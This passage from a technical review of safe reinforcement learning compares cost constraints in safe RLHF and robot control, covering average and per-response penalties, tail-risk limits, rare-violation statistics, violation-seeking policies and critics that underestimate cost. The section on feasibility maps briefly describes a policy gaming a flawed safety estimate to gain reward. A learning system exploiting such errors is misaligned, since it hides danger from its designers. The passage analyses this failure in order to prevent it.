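Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, deliberately keep the constraint on the average. They argue that enforcing safety on every sample would require a worst-case limit over all possible responses and lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". A single extreme response or cost-model mistake can dominate training that always targets the worst violation.

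Their method maximises

$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-d,\;0\big),$$

where $c$ is the cost of a response, $d$ is the limit and $\lambda$ is fixed. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. The reason is simple. A larger violation would incur a penalty of more than $R_{\max}$, which no reward could make up for, so any policy that obeyed the limit would score higher.

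This penalty still lets low-cost responses offset harmful ones. The cost model outputs a harm score between 0 and 1. With a limit of 0.5, two responses with costs of 0.05 and 0.9 average 0.475, so the penalty is zero. Applying the penalty to each response separately gives 0 and 0.4, an average of 0.2. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the separate penalties is never less than the penalty on the average cost.

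Pandit and colleagues cite this inequality because they penalise individual responses after training. Their model writes 10 candidate responses, and a program picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for that response's cost. In a test on 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 for the Safe RLHF model.

The objection applies less to RePO than to a true worst-case method. RePO averages the rectified costs, so each response in a batch of 128 has a weight of 1/128, and Peng and colleagues report no loss of helpfulness. Penalizing the average can also make a model too cautious. When Pandit and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 30, every response counted as safe under their cost model, but many became much less helpful.

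The objection is stronger when the cost model makes mistakes. If it scores a safe response above zero, RePO penalises that response, and nothing else in the batch can offset the error. Pandit and colleagues report that the Safe RLHF cost model labelled 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Peng and colleagues, who used the published Safe RLHF cost model in training. On their test prompts, the cost model rated 91% of the responses from Alpaca-7B trained with Safe RLHF as safe, and GPT-4o rated 81% as safe in a sample of 100.

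Pandit and colleagues also had people judge models trained with each combination of cost model and penalty. Changing only the penalty raised the share of safe responses from 64.0% to 70.3%, changing only the cost model raised it to 75.3%, and changing both raised it to 93.6%. None of these models was trained with a penalty on each response, so the experiment doesn't test whether such a penalty is brittle. For now, the evidence favours counting each unsafe response, as long as the cost model separates safe responses from unsafe ones roughly correctly.

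### Limits on every step

For a robot, the equivalent of a limit on every response is a limit on every step. But an episode of 1,000 steps would need 1,000 constraints, and Zhao and colleagues note that the computing time would grow almost with the cube of the episode's length. They limit the highest cost in the episode instead. The agent keeps a record $M_t$ of the highest cost so far, and each step counts only by the amount it exceeds that record:

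$$D_t=\max(C_t-M_t,\;0).$$

If the costs of five steps are 0, 2, 1, 5 and 0, the running maximum increases by 0, 2, 0, 3 and 0. These increases add up to 5, the highest cost. Since the maximum can be written as a sum over steps, algorithms designed for sums can be adapted to it.

Idle steps don't lower a maximum, and Zhao and colleagues don't discount the increments, so this limit prevents dilution, as well as postponement within an episode. If every cost is 0 or 1, the expected maximum is the probability that an episode contains any violation. The drawback is that once a robot has touched one hazard, touching ten more doesn't raise the maximum.

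Zhao and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with a cost limit of zero. In most tasks the cost per episode fell to nearly zero, while methods that limited cumulative cost to zero levelled off at higher costs. The running record made learning harder. After the highest cost of an episode has occurred, every later step has a target value of zero, so zeros dominate the critic's training data. To correct this, they discarded zeros until zeros were no more common than the other values. When they kept all the zeros, a simulated drone earned less reward and incurred more cost. The guarantee covers only the expected maximum cost, so individual episodes can still violate the limit.

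### Limits on the worst outcomes

A designer might accept a high cost, but only in a small fraction of episodes. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, study the requirement that an episode's total cost $C$ exceed a limit $\ell$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This constrains the value at risk, a finance term for the lowest cost level that a policy exceeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The conditional value at risk is the average cost in the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes.

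The robot with 39 clean episodes and one episode with 1,000 violations has an average cost of 25. With $\varepsilon$ set to 5%, its value at risk is zero, because only 2.5% of its episodes have any cost, and it would still be zero if the bad episode were ten times worse. Of the three measures, only the conditional value at risk clearly reflects the bad episode. It is 500, the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, which are two of the 40, with costs of 1,000 and 0.

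Both tail measures use an episode's total cost, so if that total were discounted, an agent could still benefit from postponing costs. Tangri and Calliess did not discount costs in their experiments.

Their own method, called Canary, uses only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the total cost. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution with a finite variance and any $k>0$,

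$$P(C-\mu\ge k)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+k^2}.$$

Set $k=\ell-\mu$, the distance from the mean to the limit, and require the right-hand side to be at most $\varepsilon$. Rearranging gives

$$\ell-\mu\;\ge\;\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.02$, the square root is 7, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. Any policy that meets this condition also satisfies the limit on the conditional value at risk, and any policy that satisfies that limit also satisfies the limit on the value at risk.

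The rule also rejects some safe policies, because it has to hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance. Suppose an episode's total cost is either 0 or 10, with equal probability. The total never exceeds 10, so the policy is safe under a limit of 12. But the mean and the standard deviation are both 5, so the Cantelli condition rejects the policy unless the limit is at least 40.

Tangri and Calliess trained agents on three simulated tasks, with 30 runs per method and a target of exceeding the limit in at most 2% of episodes. These are the averages over the second half of training for Canary, for a method that limits the conditional value at risk, and for PPO, which has no constraint:

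| Task | Measure | Canary | Conditional value at risk | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a limited battery | Episodes over the limit | 0.2% | 3.8% | 69.4% |
| | Reward | 81 | 123 | 1,321 |
| Navigation among hazards | Episodes over the limit | 1.1% | 1.5% | 51.2% |
| | Reward | 4.0 | 6.4 | 69.0 |
| Crossing an icy grid | Episodes over the limit | 1.6% | 2.0% | 30.8% |
| | Reward | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1.0 |

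Canary exceeded the limit least often on every task. It met the target in all runs with the four-legged robot and in 87% of runs on each of the other tasks. The rival method also met the target in 87% of runs on the navigation task and earned more reward than Canary, but it missed the target in every run with the four-legged robot. A policy that truly satisfied a limit on the conditional value at risk would have met the target, so the misses must come from errors in estimation or optimisation.

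Canary also violated its own constraint, the Cantelli condition, on the cost distribution at the end of every run on the robot and navigation tasks. Most of those runs still met the 2% target, because the condition is much stricter.

### Stricter constraints still depend on samples

All these methods estimate their constraints from finite data. RePO adjusts $\lambda$ using the average rectified cost of a batch, and Zhao and colleagues estimate the expected maximum from recent episodes. A limit on the worst outcomes relies on even less data, since the worst 2% of 30 episodes is less than one episode.

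Tangri and Calliess compare the sampling noise with the size of the quantity being estimated. For $N$ episodes, the relative variance of a direct count of episodes over the limit scales as $1/(pN)$, where $p$ is their true share. It scales as $1/(\varepsilon N)$ for the conditional value at risk, and as $1/(fN)$ for the Cantelli condition, where $f$ is the share of episodes with any cost. The Cantelli condition therefore has a large advantage when nearly every episode has some cost, as with battery use, but the advantage largely disappears when most episodes have none, as with collisions.

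The stability result also assumes that rare extreme episodes don't account for too much of the variance, and the bound on violations leaves out estimation error. Suppose a policy's cost is 10 in 97% of episodes and 1,000 in 3%, and the constraint allows at most 2% of episodes to cost more than 100. The policy violates the constraint, but 40% of batches of 30 episodes contain no high-cost episodes. In those batches, the estimated mean is 10 and the estimated variance is zero, so the policy passes the Cantelli test too.

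## When the data contain too few violations

A dangerous policy can avoid violations by luck, but this becomes less likely as its record gets longer. A short calculation gives the violation rates that a clean record of a given length rules out.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a policy violates its constraint in a share $p$ of episodes, and the episodes are independent. The probability that $n$ episodes in a row are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to reject any value of $p$ that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$, so

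$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the exact version for small medical trials and warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because no patient in a small trial had a particular side effect.

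| Clean episodes | Highest violation rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The delivery robot from earlier had a limit of 0.02 collisions per episode. It needed 149 clean episodes to rule out a higher rate, but it accepted Route B after 20, when a rate of 0.13 was still possible.

The same test fails many safe policies. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.01, half the limit, completes 149 episodes without a violation only 22% of the time. Engineers can allow one violation instead, but then they need 236 episodes to rule out a rate above 0.02.

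Counting each step as an independent trial makes a clean record look stronger than it is. A batch of 30 episodes in Safety Gym contains 30,000 steps, but a robot that is far from any hazard at one step will still be far from it at the next. Adding up clean episodes from successive versions of a policy also overstates the evidence, because the total limits only their average violation rate, and the latest version may be worse than the average.

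### When a few violations do turn up

The number of episodes with a violation varies from batch to batch with a variance of $np(1-p)$. Dividing the count by $n$ gives the estimated rate, whose standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. As a share of the true rate, this is

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

With 1,000 episodes, the relative error in the estimated violation rate is about 9% when the true rate is 0.1, 31% when it is 0.01 and 100% when it is 0.001. Reducing the error to 10% takes 900 episodes at a rate of 0.1 and 99,900 at a rate of 0.001. Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem when they estimate an accident rate by dividing accidents by tests. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* calls this method severely inefficient, and Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for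 autonomous vehicles*, put the required driving at hundreds of millions of miles.

The absolute error, however, falls as violations become rarer. With 1,000 episodes, it is 0.003 at a violation rate of 0.01 and 0.001 at a rate of 0.001. If an algorithm only has to compare the average with a limit of 0.02, the comparison is therefore easier when the policy is very safe.

Learning which states and actions lead to harm is harder. At a rate of 0.001, a thousand episodes contain about one violation, so a cost critic has only that one example to learn from.

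*Trial without Error* (2017) shows how quickly violations can become rare as an agent learns. In one experiment, a person watched an agent learn the video game Pong and blocked it from entering a forbidden zone, until there were enough labelled examples to train a program to do the blocking. This took four hours and 120 examples of forbidden moves. At first, one observation in 166 was a forbidden move, but once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one in 100,000 was. If the agent had avoided the zone that well from the start, collecting the 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

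Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity, and they prove a result about its effect on neural network training. Training uses a batch of data to estimate a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network. Suppose that only a share $q$ of the data is safety-critical and that the rest contributes nothing to the gradient on average but still adds noise. If the size of a sample's contribution doesn't depend on whether it is critical, the gradient estimated from all the data has at least $1/q$ times the variance of one that ignores the non-critical data. With one critical sample in a thousand, the variance is at least 1,000 times as large. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in the rarity of the events, but they define rarity as the logarithm of $1/q$, so the bound is still $1/q$.

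### The safety paradox

An agent in constrained reinforcement learning produces its own training data, so it can cause this shortage itself. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, argue that this creates a self-defeating cycle. As a policy becomes safer, its trajectories contain fewer violations, so the agent's learned estimate of which states are dangerous becomes less accurate. The next policy relies on that estimate and may therefore be less safe. Yang, Teh and colleagues contrast this with tasks where rewards are rare, in which each success gives the agent more of the data it needs.

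The map is what they call a feasibility function. A state is feasible for a policy if the policy will never violate the constraint after starting there. A feasibility function is any function of the state that is zero or less at exactly the feasible states. Their main example is the constraint decay function,

$$F^\pi(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N}\big],$$

where $x$ is the starting state, $\gamma$ is a discount factor and $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. The value is 1 if the state already violates the constraint and 0 if no violation will ever follow. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the function for systems without randomness, where $N$ is a single number. With randomness, the function is an average over possible trajectories.

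In the experiments, $\gamma$ was 0.97, so a violation that is certain to happen in 10 steps has a value of 0.74, and one that is certain to happen in 100 steps has a value of 0.05. The function combines how likely a violation is with how soon it would happen, so a certain violation in 33 steps and a 50% chance of one in 10 steps both have a value of 0.37.

The agent learns the function from single steps. The target value is 1 if a state violates the constraint, and otherwise $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the next state. Violations are therefore the only source of values above zero. If the data contained none, a function that was zero everywhere would fit the data perfectly.

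Errors in the map matter because the map determines what the policy learns in each state. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the rule that the 2026 paper builds on. The update maximises reward in states that the map marks as feasible. In other states, it lowers the feasibility function, which makes violations less likely or later. If the map wrongly marks a dangerous state as feasible, training there pursues reward alone. The policy is then gaming the estimate in the sense used so far, because it gains reward from an error that hides its danger.

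A learned value is almost never exactly zero, so the 2026 version counts a state as feasible if its value is at most 0.1. With $\gamma=0.97$, a state that is certain to lead to a violation still counts as feasible if the violation is 76 or more steps away. Yang and colleagues justify the threshold by assuming that any state that leads to a violation does so within a bounded number of steps.

### What the two theorems prove

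Both theorems concern states from which the policy will eventually violate the constraint. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of $N$ from such a state. Run the policy $K$ times from there and average the values of $\gamma^N$ to get an estimate $\hat F$. One theorem limits the expected error of this estimate, relative to the true value:

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat F-F}{F}\right|\;\le\;\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt K}+\frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\,\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}.$$

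The right-hand side grows if the time to the first violation becomes longer on average or more variable. The other theorem is that, far from a violation, a safer policy has at least as much variance in $N$, where "safer" means that the policy's next step is less likely to bring it closer to a violation. Together, the theorems imply that the error bound rises as the policy becomes safer.

A robot ten squares from a hazard illustrates the variance result. At each step it moves one square towards the hazard with probability $p$ and one square away otherwise. The mean time to reach the hazard is $10/(2p-1)$ and the variance is $10\cdot 4p(1-p)/(2p-1)^3$. When $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the mean rises from 12.5 to 50 steps and the standard deviation from about 3 to 35. (Yang and colleagues work through a similar example but multiply the variance by the square of the distance. This overstates the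 variance without changing its direction.)

However, the proof concerns an upper bound on the error, which can rise while the error stays the same. Suppose the first violation comes after either 50 or 150 steps, with equal probability, and $\gamma=0.97$. The mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 50. With 10,000 trajectories, the expected relative error is below 1%, but the bound is about 4,900%. More trajectories would barely lower the bound, because its second term doesn't contain $K$. The error itself does shrink to zero as trajectories are added, because the estimate is an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1.

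Delaying both outcomes by 100 steps raises the bound to about 1,026. The delay multiplies every $\gamma^N$ by the same factor, so the relative error doesn't change and the absolute error falls by 95%.

The variance theorem also does not cover most of the policies that safety training is meant to produce. It requires both policies to have at least a 50% chance of moving closer to danger at each step. If the robot in the example moves towards the hazard only 40% of the time, its chance of ever reaching the hazard is 1.7%. The mean of $N$ is then infinite, and neither theorem applies.

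For such a policy, the simple calculation for rare events supports the paradox better. If 1.7% of trajectories from a state end in a violation, a sample of 100 has a 17% chance of containing none, which makes the estimate zero and the state look safe. The theorems also hold $K$ fixed, but a policy that avoids a dangerous area will start fewer trajectories there. Both effects make a danger easier to miss as it becomes rarer.

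This reasoning also has a limit. If a policy truly never violates the constraint from a state, the correct value is zero, and every trajectory confirms it. The problem arises when the algorithm uses the map to evaluate actions the policy doesn't take. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes this for a robot that handles a bag. Its safety policy may never grasp the bag, so the stored data contain little information about what happens if the robot drags it along the table, which is the kind of action the critic has to evaluate at deployment.

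The theorems therefore make the paradox plausible but don't establish that errors rise in practice. That claim rests on experiments.

### A second policy that looks for violations

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to train a second policy that violates the constraint on purpose. Its samples go into the same store of data, called a replay buffer, as those of the main policy. The method, feasible dual policy iteration, repeats these steps:

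1. The main policy takes a step, and the program stores the result.
2. The program checks the running share of states that the map marks as feasible. If it is above 95%, the violation-seeking policy takes the next step. Otherwise, the main policy takes it. The total amount of data is the same as for the other algorithms in the comparison.
3. The program updates one feasibility function for each policy, using data from both. It reweights each sample that came from the other policy.
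4. The main policy learns to earn reward where its map marks the situation as feasible, and to avoid violations elsewhere.
5. The violation-seeking policy learns to bring about violations as surely and as soon as it can, with a penalty if its choices of action differ too much from those of the main policy.

Reweighting is necessary because the violation-seeking policy drives into hazards far more often than the main policy would. Without a correction, the map would describe a mixture of the two policies. Suppose the violation-seeking policy turns towards a hazard with probability 0.4 and the main policy with probability 0.1. The program multiplies the sample's weight by 0.1/0.4, or a quarter. It also multiplies the weight by the ratios for all earlier actions in the episode, to correct for how the agent reached the state, so two such turns give a weight of one sixteenth.

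These products can shrink almost to zero over a long episode, which is one reason for the penalty in step 5. Keeping the policies similar also keeps the new violations relevant. Yang and colleagues plot trajectories in which both policies head for the same goal, but the main policy steers around the hazards while the violation-seeking policy goes through them.

The extra violations are deliberate and continue throughout training. Yang and colleagues designed the method for simulators, where a collision does no damage. Only the finished main policy is supposed to be used outside the simulator. Training a physical robot this way would cause the accidents the constraint is meant to prevent.

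### What happened in the simulations

The experiments covered 14 environments from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark in the style of Safety Gym. In eight, a robot navigates among obstacles, and in the other six, a walking, running or swimming robot must stay below a speed limit. Each algorithm trained for two million steps with five random seeds. The most informative comparison is between the full method and the same algorithm without the violation-seeking policy.

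Without that policy, violating samples made up less than 1% of the replay buffer in nearly all environments during the last tenth of training. With it, their share was about ten times as high in most environments. The version without it also had sudden rises in cost, even late in training, while the full method's cost stayed near zero.

The average costs show a benefit on some tasks and none on others. Here, cost is the number of steps per episode that violate the constraint, averaged over the last tenth of training, with the standard deviation across seeds:

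| Task | Cost without the second policy | Cost with it | Reward without | Reward with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reaching a goal | 0.61 ± 0.24 | 0.09 ± 0.06 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| Simple robot, pushing a box | 0.78 ± 0.52 | 0.44 ± 0.67 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2,809 | 2,832 |
| Walker2d, speed limit | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2,787 | 2,620 |
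| Humanoid, speed limit | 0.09 ± 0.08 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |

The clearest improvement is on the goal task. On the box task, the difference is smaller than the variation between seeds, and a competing method that subtracted a fixed penalty for violations had a cost of 0.38. On HalfCheetah, there were no violations left to remove. The 2023 paper on feasible policy iteration also reports zero violations on simple tasks without a second policy. So the cycle that Yang and colleagues describe isn't inevitable, even when an algorithm learns its map from its own data.

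To test the map itself, they compared the learned values with values calculated from complete trajectories, using 100,000 states from trained policies in each of four navigation environments. The errors clustered narrowly and symmetrically around zero with the violation-seeking policy, and were much more spread out without it. This comparison is the most direct evidence for the paradox because it measures the error that the theorems only bound.

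It doesn't prove that the number of violations was the cause. The violation-seeking policy also visits different states, and a more varied set of data might improve the map even if few of the extra samples were violations. A further experiment on eight environments varied how readily the violation-seeking policy took over. Yang and colleagues express cost here relative to that of unconstrained PPO:

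| Share of feasible states that triggers the second policy | Average cost relative to PPO |
|---|---|
| Above 98% | 0.7% |
| Above 95% | 0.3% |
| Above 90% | 0.1% |
| Above 50% | 2.0% |

From 98% to 90%, using the violation-seeking policy more often went with lower cost, as the paradox predicts. The increase at 50% comes almost entirely from one task, in which a car pushes a box. When Yang and colleagues allowed the two policies to differ more, the cost on this task rose from 1.6% to 38.7% of PPO's, and the reward almost disappeared. They attribute the failures in both cases to data that no longer resembled the main policy's own.

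### Why not replay the old violations?

An agent that has become safe usually committed many violations earlier, and storing those is much better than causing new ones. Whether storing them is enough depends on why the map gets worse. One possible reason is that the neural network forgets.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues showed this with a simple game in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). A player on a hill earns more reward higher up but falls off if it goes too far. A deep Q-network, a standard type of agent, soon learned to stay away from the edge. Because it then avoided the edge, its data came to consist mostly of safe states, and it eventually learned to walk uphill wherever it was. After falling, it relearned the danger, then later forgot it again.

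The Pong experiments in *Trial without Error* test the explanation more directly. A trained agent still attempted the forbidden move 0.012 times per episode, although it received a large penalty for each attempt. When the researchers switched learning off, the rate fell to 0.003, because continued training had been making the agent forget what it already knew. Randomness in the agent's choices caused some of the remaining attempts. An agent that always took its most probable action made 0.079 attempts per episode with learning on and none with learning off.

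Prioritised replay is the best-known way to make more use of rare events in storage. An ordinary replay buffer gives every stored step the same chance of selection for training. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, instead select step $i$ with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}},$$

where the priority $p_i$ is roughly the size of the network's latest prediction error on that step. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives uniform selection. Suppose a buffer holds 10 violations with an error of 1 and 9,990 safe steps with an error of 0.01. With $\alpha=0.6$, violations make up 1.6% of the selected steps instead of 0.1%.

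This sampling is biased towards surprising steps, so the algorithm also gives each step a smaller weight the more likely it was to be selected. By the end of training, the weights fully cancel the bias. Violations then come up more often but count for less each time, so their total influence is on average the same as under uniform selection. The method learned faster on Atari games and beat uniform replay on 41 of 49. However, Schaul and colleagues take the contents of the buffer as given. If its only violations are ten collisions with the same wall, replaying them more often doesn't give the network any other violations to learn from.

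For this reason, Yang and colleagues argue that only new violations can break the cycle. They didn't test prioritised replay, so they have no direct comparison, but their setup lends the argument some support. The replay buffer had room for two million steps, the full length of training, so the algorithm probably never discarded its early violations, yet its map was still inaccurate without the violation-seeking policy. However, those violations were a tiny share of the buffer, and uniform selection would rarely have picked them.

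In the hill game, Lipton and colleagues made the agent replay its falls more often, but it did no better than before. Their own method instead used old falls to train a second network to recognise the last few states before a fall. Half of each training batch came from a buffer of these states and half from a buffer of safe states. The agent then received a penalty for entering a state that this network rated as dangerous. All the agents with this addition stopped falling within 14 runs of the game. On the Atari game Seaquest, however, the method increased reward but did not reduce the rate of catastrophes.

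Old violations can provide enough data if the agent learns to recognise the states that lead to them and the danger stays in the same place. In the hill game, for example, the hill has only two edges, so an agent that has fallen off both has seen every kind of accident the game allows. But a robot that learns to move faster or take a new route can fail in ways that no earlier version did.

More recent methods use the same idea. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a four-legged robot with a critic that predicts whether it will fail within the next half-second. They keep safe and unsafe data in separate buffers and mix them in a fixed ratio, because failures become rare as the policy improves. Their robot handled pushes and uneven ground better than robots trained with the competing methods,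 but they changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the buffers helped. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) stores unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost when the agent returns to similar ones. The paper reports far fewer violations during training, with rewards comparable to those of other methods.

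Neither method needs a policy that breaks the rules on purpose, so stored violations are the more practical choice for a robot that learns in the real world. However, they can't reveal a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet.

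## Choosing a policy by an estimate that contains errors

More violations in the data make a cost estimate more accurate, but some random error always remains. The delivery robot's choice of Route B showed that an estimate can be right on average and still be too low for the option an algorithm picks.

### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Suppose two actions each have a true expected cost of 10, and a cost critic independently estimates each one as 8 or 12, with equal probability. Both estimates are right on average. An agent that picks the action with the lower estimate gets an 8 three times out of four, and a 12 only when both estimates are too high. The estimate for the action it picks therefore averages 9, although the true expected cost is still 10. With five such actions, the average falls to about 8.1.

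The general result has a short proof. Let $Q(a)$ be the true cost of action $a$ and $\varepsilon(a)$ the error in its estimate, which averages zero. The lowest estimate can't be higher than the estimate for any particular action $b$, so

$$\min_a\big[Q(a)+\varepsilon(a)\big]\le Q(b)+\varepsilon(b).$$

Averaging over the errors removes $\varepsilon(b)$ from the right-hand side. What remains holds for every $b$, including the action with the lowest true cost, and therefore

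$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a\big(Q(a)+\varepsilon(a)\big)\Big]\le\min_a Q(a).$$

Wu and colleagues use this inequality to explain why off-policy methods underestimate cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues also start from it in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*.

The size of the bias depends on the alternatives. If the true costs were 10 and 20, errors of 2 could never change the choice, and the lowest estimate would be right on average. The lowest estimate would also be right on average if both actions always had the same error. The bias is largest when many options are about equally good and their errors are unrelated. A robot that chooses motor commands from a continuous range has many nearly identical options.

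A constrained agent also weighs reward, so the bias depends on $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is zero, the cost estimates don't affect the choice and so cause no bias of this kind. As $\lambda$ grows, the choice depends more on them, and the bias approaches its full size. The estimate is therefore least reliable when the algorithm puts the most weight on reducing cost.

### How one low estimate spreads

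A cost critic usually learns by bootstrapping, which means its own predictions form part of its training targets. The target for a step is the recorded cost plus $\gamma$ times the predicted cost from the next state. If the prediction for the next state is too low, the target for the current step is also too low.

Suppose that in every state, picking the lowest of several noisy estimates gives a value that is 1 too low. The value for the last state in a chain is then 1 too low. With $\gamma=0.99$, the error for the state before it is 0.99 from the last state plus 1 of its own, or 1.99, and the error for the state before that is 2.97. Over a long chain, these small errors add up to nearly 100. This is a worst case, because many states have one clearly best action and further training corrects some of the errors.

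The low estimate also affects the penalty. The Lagrangian method described earlier adjusts $\lambda$ using costs measured in fresh episodes, but the off-policy method of Wu and colleagues uses the critic's prediction. A single error therefore draws the policy towards the action that the critic underestimates and also lowers $\lambda$, which weakens the penalty on every costly action.

### Several critics instead of one

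To measure the error in practice, Wu and colleagues trained SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian version of the standard off-policy algorithm SAC. During training, they repeatedly ran the current policy for 100 extra episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's prediction. On both example tasks they present, the prediction was far too low and the policy did a poor job of satisfying the constraint.

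Their first remedy is to train several critics on the same data, starting from different random weights, and to replace the single prediction with

$$\hat Q_{\text{UCB}}=\text{mean}+k\times\text{standard deviation},$$

where both are taken across the critics. The idea is that the critics will disagree where data are scarce, and the disagreement will raise the estimate. Suppose the limit is 25, the true cost is 27, and four critics predict 20, 22, 26 and 28. Their mean is 24, which would lower $\lambda$. Their standard deviation is 3.2, so with $k=0.5$ the estimate becomes 25.6, and $\lambda$ rises as it should.

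Wu and colleagues call this an upper confidence bound and use $k=0.5$ on all but one of the benchmark tasks. This margin is modest, because if the true cost were normally distributed around the mean with that standard deviation, it would fall below the bound only 69% of the time.

A higher estimate also makes the agent more cautious than it has to be, by an amount that fluctuates with the critics' disagreement. The second remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, is meant to steady this. In the policy update, it replaces $\lambda$ with

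$$\tilde\lambda=\max\{0,\;\lambda+\rho\,(\hat Q_{\text{UCB}}-d)\},$$

where $\rho$ is a positive constant. With $\lambda=8$ and $\rho=10$, the effective penalty is 13 when the estimate is 0.5 above the limit and 3 when it is 0.5 below. The penalty reacts immediately to the current violation, much as it does in the controller of Stooke and colleagues. A steadier policy keeps returning to the same states, which gives the critics more data there. They then agree more closely, and the estimate moves down towards the true cost. Wu and colleagues observed this convergence on two tasks.

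The combined method is called conservative augmented Lagrangian, or CAL. Its tests covered Safety Gym tasks and simulated walking and running robots with speed limits, with six runs per task. CAL clearly outperformed three other off-policy methods when data were limited. It also earned about as much reward as the best on-policy methods, with far fewer steps and fewer violations during training. None of the on-policy methods satisfied the constraint on every task.

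CAL updated its networks 20 times per step on most tasks, more often than its off-policy competitors did. To test whether this explained its advantage, Wu and colleagues raised the competitors' update rates on two tasks. The competitors earned higher rewards but did not satisfy the constraints any better. But with the margin removed ($k=0$), CAL committed many more violations, and on two tasks it never settled on a policy within the limit.

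Results were more mixed in a trial on a real advertising platform. The program bid for advertising slots on behalf of 47,244 advertisers, each with a target return on investment, and could change its policy only once a week. Its objective was to maximise the total amount advertisers paid, and in the fourth week that total was more than twice as high under CAL as under the best alternative. CAL missed the return targets at a rate of 17.3%, compared with 19.5% for that alternative. The cautious estimate was an improvement, but many violations remained.

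### When all the critics are wrong together

Disagreement between critics can't reveal an error that they all share, just as disagreement between the 500 reward models in the plant-watering experiment couldn't. If the data contain no violations, every critic can fit them by predicting a cost near zero. Suppose the four critics predict 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.1 for a policy whose true cost is 27. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so even with $k=20$ the estimate would be only 1.05.

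Wu and colleagues report a milder case, on a task where a robot has to press buttons while avoiding obstacles. Early in training, the estimate that was meant to be an upper bound did not overestimate the cost. They attribute this to costs being rare in that task, which made them harder to learn.

Gao and colleagues tested a related remedy that trains two critics and uses the higher of their predictions. It reduced the underestimate on two navigation tasks, and they attribute what remained to correlation between the two networks.

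Optimisation also makes the bound less reliable. Suppose an upper bound is correct 95% of the time for any one action, and the agent compares ten actions whose errors are independent. There is about a 40% chance that at least one bound is too low, and an agent looking for low costs is especially likely to pick that action.

### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues looked for the same underestimate in two other algorithms, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and the PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues. They compared each critic's predicted cost with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. Both algorithms consistently underestimated the cost in several environments.

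The measurement of the bias is more convincing than the explanation for it. Gao and colleagues derive the bias for Q-learning, where the critic's target contains a minimum over actions. CPO and the PID Lagrangian method train a critic on fresh trajectories from the current policy, without taking that minimum. The bias can still arise when the policy changes in response to the critic's errors, but it may have other causes. For instance, Gao and colleagues note that a critic's random initial values are likely to be too low in high-cost regions and take time to rise during training.

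Their remedy, the memory of unsafe states mentioned in the previous section, doesn't depend on which explanation is right. The method, called Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), stores states in which the previous version of the policy incurred a cost, and calculates the extra cost as follows:

1. The program compresses each state into a shorter list of numbers, in a way that roughly preserves distances between states.
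2. For the current state, it finds the ten most similar states in memory.
3. It converts each distance $l$ into a similarity of $0.001/(l^2+0.001)$, adds up the ten similarities and takes the square root.
4. After rescaling, it multiplies the result by a factor $\beta$ and adds this to the recorded cost in the critic's training target.

Before rescaling, the extra cost is 3.2 for a state identical to all ten neighbours, 0.95 for a state at a distance of 0.1 from each, and 0.1 for a state at a distance of 1 from each.

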